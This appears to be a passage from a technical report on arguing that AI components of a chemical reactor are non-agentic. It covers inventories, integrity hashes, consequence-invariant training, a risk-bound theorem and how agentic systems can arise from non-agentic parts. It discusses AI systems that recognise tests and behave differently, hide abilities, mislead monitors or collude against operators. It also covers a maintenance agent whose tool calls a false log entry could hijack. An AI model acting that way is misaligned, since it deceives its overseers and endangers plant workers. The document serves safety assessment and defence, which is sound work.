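Each premise also needs a list of defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim could be false despite its evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters beside the claims they apply to. One example is a test that an AI agent wrote, which counts as evidence about the agent's work but is also the agent's own output. The reactor would have this problem if the maintenance agent wrote the program that checks the estimator's files.

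### Boundary, parameters and memory

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons, which matters more than classifying its architecture. The same inventory is the natural starting point for showing that a subsystem is not an agent. The estimator receives about a dozen sensor readings and sends one number a minute to the operators' screen and the plant's database. Its inventory should include the operators, who act on the number, and the crew at the storage tank.

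Engineers can compare this list with a month of recorded network traffic. The comparison would reveal a scheduling program that reads the estimates every night, but miss one that reads them once a year. A single unlisted reader invalidates the boundary premise, because nobody has considered what it does with the estimates.

The evidence that the parameters stay fixed can be much stronger. When engineers approve the estimator, they compute a cryptographic hash of its files, a short code calculated from every bit. With a good hash function, even a tiny change to one parameter gives a different code. Monitoring software recomputes the hash every hour and raises an alarm if it has changed.

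The hash check misses changes to anything the hash leaves out. For example, a separate program might add a correction to every estimate and update that correction each night from the laboratory results. The network's files would stay identical, but the component as a whole would be learning in service. The check therefore has to cover the corrections, the scaling of the sensor readings and the software that runs the network. The owner can check a model on a supplier's computers only if the supplier cooperates. Lee and colleagues point out that updates outside the owner's control undermine the assumption that an assured configuration can be frozen after certification.

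The strictest requirement on memory comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a non-agentic AI system. Its predictor must be stateless, so each answer depends only on the current question and no writable memory lasts from one question to the next. Testers can check this in the estimator by replaying 10,000 recorded inputs in two different orders and comparing the two outputs for each input. If the estimator averages the last ten readings, it must store ten values, and the replay has to keep each group of ten together, but the estimator does not need a record of how operators responded to last month's estimates.

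Memory can also be outside the component. An estimator that reads its own past estimates from the plant's database has memory, even if its code stores nothing. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed excluding both internal and external persistent recurrence.

A lack of memory is weak evidence against long strategies in any component that acts directly on the plant, because the plant can preserve the effects of earlier actions. For example, if a reactor's setpoint controller runs the early hours cold, unreacted material builds up and affects later sensor readings. A controller with no memory could respond to those readings with a hot finish, completing a strategy that spans the whole batch.

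### Consequence-invariant training

The training premise matters most, and the 2026 paper gives the most careful account of it. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. The predictor may answer questions about consequences, including those of publishing its own answers, but its training must be consequence-invariant. This means that no part of the training objective, the rule for updating parameters or the choice between saved versions may favour a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause.

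The estimator can meet this requirement. Its training compares estimates with stored laboratory results, and the training computer needs no connection to the plant. If the supplier keeps the data, the code, the software versions and the random numbers, an assessor can repeat the training and should obtain the same network. The assessor also needs a record of every version the supplier rejected and why.

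Those reasons matter because people can select a network for its consequences even when the training code does not. Suppose a plant tries three estimators for a month each and keeps the one that coincided with the highest profit. Profit has then determined which network the plant installed, even though it appears nowhere in the training code. Choosing by accuracy in service is also a violation, since an estimator can become more accurate by making batches more predictable.

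Selection among versions can pass on only a limited amount of information about consequences. One choice among three versions can pass on at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A supplier that picks the best of 100 versions every month can pass on up to 80 bits a year. A small number of bits does not prove that the selection was harmless, but it leaves much less room for a complicated strategy to develop.

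This requirement conflicts with good maintenance, because a plant should withdraw an estimator that performs badly in service, and that decision depends on consequences. Engineers can largely avoid the conflict by separating withdrawal from replacement. They withdraw the faulty version at once, find the cause, add suitable laboratory records to the training data, and choose the next version by its accuracy on a fixed test set. Bengio and colleagues likewise allow later observations to be added to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

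### The formal version

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Exchanging the labels of two futures that were equally probable beforehand, throughout the setup, gives each predictor a counterpart that behaves the same way with the labels exchanged. The definition requires the training process to treat each predictor and its counterpart alike.

In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and published predictions affect the direction. Left and right are otherwise equivalent. A predictor that respects this symmetry cannot steer the marker from both sides towards a point five steps right of the centre, because that would require treating right differently from left. It could still steer the marker towards the centre, since that behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries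 the situation has. A reactor may have few useful ones, because the reaction can run away when the vessel is too hot but not when it is too cold.

The paper's main theorem concerns a predictor behind a guardrail, which is software that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would still raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit. The theorem states:

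probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Each possible predictor belongs to a group defined by how far its answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply any group's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share is therefore at most *C* × *R* in every group and on average over all groups.

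If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If training rewarded the harmful outcome, *C* could be a trillion, and the bound would then be 1, which rules nothing out. Consequence-invariance is the reason to expect a small *C*. But the theorem assumes a limit on *C* without deriving it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

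The argument for a small *R* is that some harms require many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before such a harm occurred. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Real errors are not independent, so the figure only illustrates how quickly the share could shrink.

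Most industrial accidents do not need that much coordination. One high estimate could lead operators to pump half-reacted material into the storage tank. If 1% of equally accurate predictors made that error and the guardrail failed to stop it, *R* would be at least 0.01, and the theorem would offer almost no reassurance. The theorem is much more useful against a component that would have to deceive people for months to cause harm than against one that could cause harm with a single wrong estimate.

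Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, malicious inputs, groups of interacting predictors, and the safety of any agentic software built around the predictor. The theorem also does not cover data that contains too little information to recognise a hazard, or data that someone selected to steer the result. The paper presents requirements and proofs, but no trained system that meets them.

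This kind of training is also not enough for the network that copies operators, because the operators chose the recorded setpoints for their effects. Bengio and colleagues address a similar problem in text by recording most sources as claims somebody made, so the predictor treats a person's stated goal as something to explain. The estimator does not have this problem because its targets are laboratory measurements rather than choices.

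### Limits on what the outputs can do

MacDermott and colleagues' theorem gives a score of zero for any outcome that a component cannot influence, so cutting every path from the estimator to the plant would justify treating the estimator as non-agentic in that arrangement, but would also make it useless. A realistic version of the reach premise therefore allows some influence but limits it.

Suppose the plant's rules permit release only between the fifth and seventh hours of a batch, and only after a laboratory sample has confirmed the concentration. The estimate can then affect when operators take the sample. As long as the cooling keeps working, the worst possible sequence of estimates would waste two hours of production and lead to some unnecessary samples. Software can enforce the time limits, and a lock on the release valve can enforce the sampling requirement.

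Limits on a controller's reach are strong evidence about harm but almost no evidence about agency. A controller trained to increase profit still selects setpoints for their effects when separate software keeps those setpoints between 56 °C and 66 °C. The assumption that its reach is limited fails if people find a way around the limits, for example if a night crew without a laboratory technician starts entering the estimate in place of the sample result.

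### Changing the consequences in a test

A component that selects outputs for their effects might behave differently if those effects changed. Replaying recorded readings while changing what happens after each output cannot reveal this in a frozen, deterministic component without memory. Such a component always gives the same output for the same input, so it would pass the test even if it were a setpoint controller trained for profit.

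A more informative trial lets the component observe the altered effects of its outputs. Testers can reverse the heater in a simulator, so that a command for more heat cools the vessel. A PID controller will change its output in response, but this will drive the temperature further from the setpoint. If a frozen network with some memory starts to reverse its commands and restores the temperature, it has adjusted to the new consequences and should not be labelled non-agentic. A network that fails to adjust may still have learned in training which outputs produce good results under normal conditions.

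This test is therefore best applied to the supplier's whole development process. In the earlier example, the supplier's monthly selection favoured an estimator that read 2 points low over an unbiased one with a typical error of 3 points. Testers can simulate the same monthly selection in a plant where operators ignore the estimates. There, the biased version has an error of √(2² + 3²), about 3.6 points, so the process keeps the unbiased one. Because the selected estimator depends on what people do with the estimates, this development process fails the training premise, even though each network learned only from stored records.

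Language models need a different version of the test, because testers can describe the consequences to them. Testers might submit two requests for a recipe that are identical except that they state in one that a chemist will check the recipe and in the other that the plant will run it immediately. A consistent difference between the recipes would show that the stated consequences affect the output. The difference might be harmless, such as more cautious temperatures in the unchecked recipe, but the supplier could no longer claim that consequences have no effect on the output.

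All these trials cover only the conditions the testers chose. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can receive very different goal-directedness scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. They suggest that changing the environment may help distinguish real goals from those that merely fit the usual behaviour, but leave this to later work.

### Why finding nothing can mean little

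Inspecting the network's activations can likewise refute the "non-agentic" label more easily than support it. If probes find a plan and changing the plan changes the behaviour, as in the Sokoban experiments, the label is wrong. But inspectors who find no plan may have looked for the wrong one. In a network that copies operators, for example, they might look for future setpoints and miss a representation of future profit.

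Inspectors can measure how often their method misses planning by testing it on networks that other engineers have deliberately trained to plan. If they recognise planning in 18 of 20 such networks, they miss about 10%, at least for planning of that kind. Without such a test, it is hard to interpret a report that inspectors found no planning. Engineers can reasonably omit the inspection for the estimator and record why, since matching laboratory results does not require comparing actions.

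The difficulty grows with the model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which AI systems detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Suppose an assessor initially gives a capable model a 50% chance of pursuing some unstated outcome. If it does, the tests have only a 20% chance of exposing it, because it usually recognises them. If it doesn't, the tests find nothing. After a clean result, the probability is:

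(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

For the estimator, the training record might justify a starting probability of 1%, and tests might expose a problem 90% of the time because the network has no input that distinguishes a test from ordinary operation. A clean result then lowers the probability to about 0.1%. These invented numbers illustrate why the same clean result deserves different weight in different cases. The estimator's probability was already low before testing because of how engineers built it.

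More tests do not necessarily help, because a component that misbehaves only when it detects that it is not being tested could pass any number of them.

Evidence from design does not depend on sampling. If a neural network was trained without access to the consequences of its outputs, that remains true for inputs nobody has tested. But this evidence requires complete and honest records, and several premises can fail together if they all rest on the same supplier's records. An assessor should repeat the training independently and measure the network traffic directly, so that the whole case cannot rest on one false document.

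### The reactor's components

| Component | Premises with good support | Premises that fail or remain open | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature trip | Boundary, memory and reach; it has no parameters to learn | None; training and inspection do not apply | Non-agentic, as the wiring diagram shows |
| PID temperature controller | Boundary, no learning, memory and reach | None; an engineer wrote the rule, so training and inspection do not apply | Non-agentic, though strongly goal-directed |
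| Concentration estimator | All except inspection, which engineers can omit, if the supplier used stored records and a fixed test set | Reach, if operators release batches on the estimate alone | Non-agentic while these conditions hold |
| Setpoint controller | Boundary; reach, if the limits cover sequences of setpoints | No learning and training fail; memory gives little protection | Agentic |
| Recipe and maintenance agent | Reach, for maintenance dates within fixed limits | Boundary, memory and training fail; tests are weak evidence | Agentic |

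Freezing the setpoint controller would satisfy the premise about learning, but the verdict on it would stay the same because training selected its policy for profit. The company could replace the controller with the network that copies operators. That network would meet the training requirement in the narrow sense, but the verdict on it would be "not established" until inspectors had looked for planning with a method of known sensitivity.

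The maintenance agent most clearly fails to qualify as non-agentic. Its inputs include any text in the log, it can read its own notes, and its developers probably rewarded answers that human evaluators preferred. A false log entry could also cause it to misuse a tool. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) warns that an attacker who hijacks a tool call in this way can cause a hazard in a physical process. Of the 61 safety papers in that survey, 23 covered functional safety, 29 covered security against attackers, and only 9 contributed to both.

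### Agentic systems made of non-agentic parts

Correctly classifying each component as agentic or non-agentic does not determine whether the plant as a whole is agentic. Suppose an engineer writes a short script to improve the reactor's yield. After each batch, the script changes the setpoint by 0.5 °C. If the estimator's reading rose, the next change is in the same direction, and if it fell, the next change is in the opposite direction. The estimator is frozen and only matches laboratory results, the database only stores numbers, and an engineer can read the whole script in a minute.

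Together, they search for the temperature with the highest reading. Without a fixed upper limit, the script could raise the temperature from 62 °C to 67 °C in ten batches. In the example of the misleading side product, that change lowers the true yield by 2 points while raising the reading by 5. The combination exploits an error in the estimator, although no part was trained or written to do that. It also learns in service, even though every file passes its integrity check, because the script keeps the setpoints that worked.

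A standing instruction for operators to raise the setpoint whenever the last increase improved the reading would create the same loop as a script.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a related result about capabilities. If a forbidden outcome requires both A and B, and one part can do only A while another can do only B, each part passes a separate check, but the combined system can reach the outcome. At the reactor, A might be reading the estimated yield and B writing the setpoint.

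Spera's method for finding such combinations starts with a list of everything the parts can do and a list of rules for which abilities together produce another. Software adds each ability whose requirements are met, then repeats until nothing new appears. For the reactor, one rule might be that a system that can read yields and store past results can also compare batches. Another might be that a system that can compare batches and write setpoints can search for higher readings. The software would then flag the script's search before anyone connected the parts.

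Spera found such joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks in which software used several tools. That figure shows that combinations are common in general software, but it is weak evidence of how often they are dangerous or how common they are in factories. The mathematics is simple, and Spera notes that security specialists have studied combined privileges for decades. The method finds only combinations that follow from the rules someone wrote down.

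If non-agentic components need fewer tests, a supplier could avoid some tests by dividing a planning system into a predictor, a scoring program and a script, and having each classified as non-agentic. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparative legal survey, warns that a mistaken definition can create safe harbours for the design choices that determine whether an agentic system causes harm. Assessors can prevent this by drawing one boundary around everything that passes information in a loop, including people who follow fixed instructions, and applying the premises again to the whole.

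### Changes that void the claim

The claim that a subsystem is non-agentic applies to one version, one set of connections and one use. Changing any of these can affect a single premise of the case or invalidate the whole case.

| Change | What it undermines | What engineers have to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or recalibration | No learning, training and all tests | Integrity record, training review and tests |
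| Supplier replaces a hosted model | Everything except the list of connections | Nearly the whole case |
| New tool or permission | Boundary and reach | Inventory, limits and the check on combinations |
| New connection or reader of the output | Boundary and reach | Inventory and the check on combinations |
| Access to stored outputs or notes | Memory | Replay tests and the search for loops |
| Choosing versions by results in the plant | Training | Selection of a version from fixed data |
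| Operators use the output for a new decision | Reach | Hazard analysis and limits |

Integrity checks will detect an altered file, but not an operator who starts relying on the estimate for a new decision. The plant can catch some of these changes by regularly comparing permissions and network traffic with the approved inventory, and by asking each shift what it uses the output for. Digital Transformation Agency guidance also recommends monitoring changes in constraints and authorisations as well as the system's behaviour. An expiry date adds some protection by forcing a review even if nobody reports a change.

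A plant could approve small updates in advance, such as annual retraining of the estimator with the same code, kinds of data and fixed selection rule. Reviewing the process once may be enough to support the training premise for several versions, but it doesn't show whether each new version gives accurate estimates, so the assessor would still need to check that.

The original argument for treating the component as non-agentic no longer applies if the component is trained on its own live results. Bengio and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover training their predictor through interaction and feedback on consequences. The company would then have to assess the component as agentic.

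### What the label permits

If a component is justifiably classed as non-agentic, an assessor can omit tests for strategic behaviour, such as checks on whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test, hides its abilities, misleads its monitors or cooperates with other components against the operators. The assessor can also search less extensively for long sequences of outputs that look harmless individually but are harmful together, provided that nothing else in the plant selects such sequences.

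The non-agentic label also supports an assumption behind ordinary statistical testing, that a component fails as often in tests as in service. A run of failure-free tests supports a claim about reliability in service only if this assumption holds. For a non-agentic component, engineers can support it by choosing representative test data. But a component that selects its outputs for their effects might pass the tests because passing leads to deployment, even if the test data are representative.

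A subsystem treated as non-agentic still needs all the ordinary safety evidence. The estimator needs accurate training labels, tests with a blocked cooling jacket, monitoring for drift, and protection against false sensor signals, and the trip needs its yearly test. If operators rely on the estimate as a safeguard, the company must also show how often the estimator fails dangerously, and the EU's machinery rules may still require a notified body. The Digital Transformation Agency notes that some of its criteria for agentic systems may also apply to non-agentic AI.

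The label therefore saves little work on the components that qualify most easily, since few assessors would have tested a twelve-input estimator for deception anyway. It would save far more work on a large, capable model, but the training record for such a model is usually incomplete, and passing tests is weak evidence that it is non-agentic. Engineers can often make better progress by assuming the worst output at every step and checking whether the plant stays safe, as they can with the agent's maintenance dates, because that argument holds whether or not the model is pursuing a goal.
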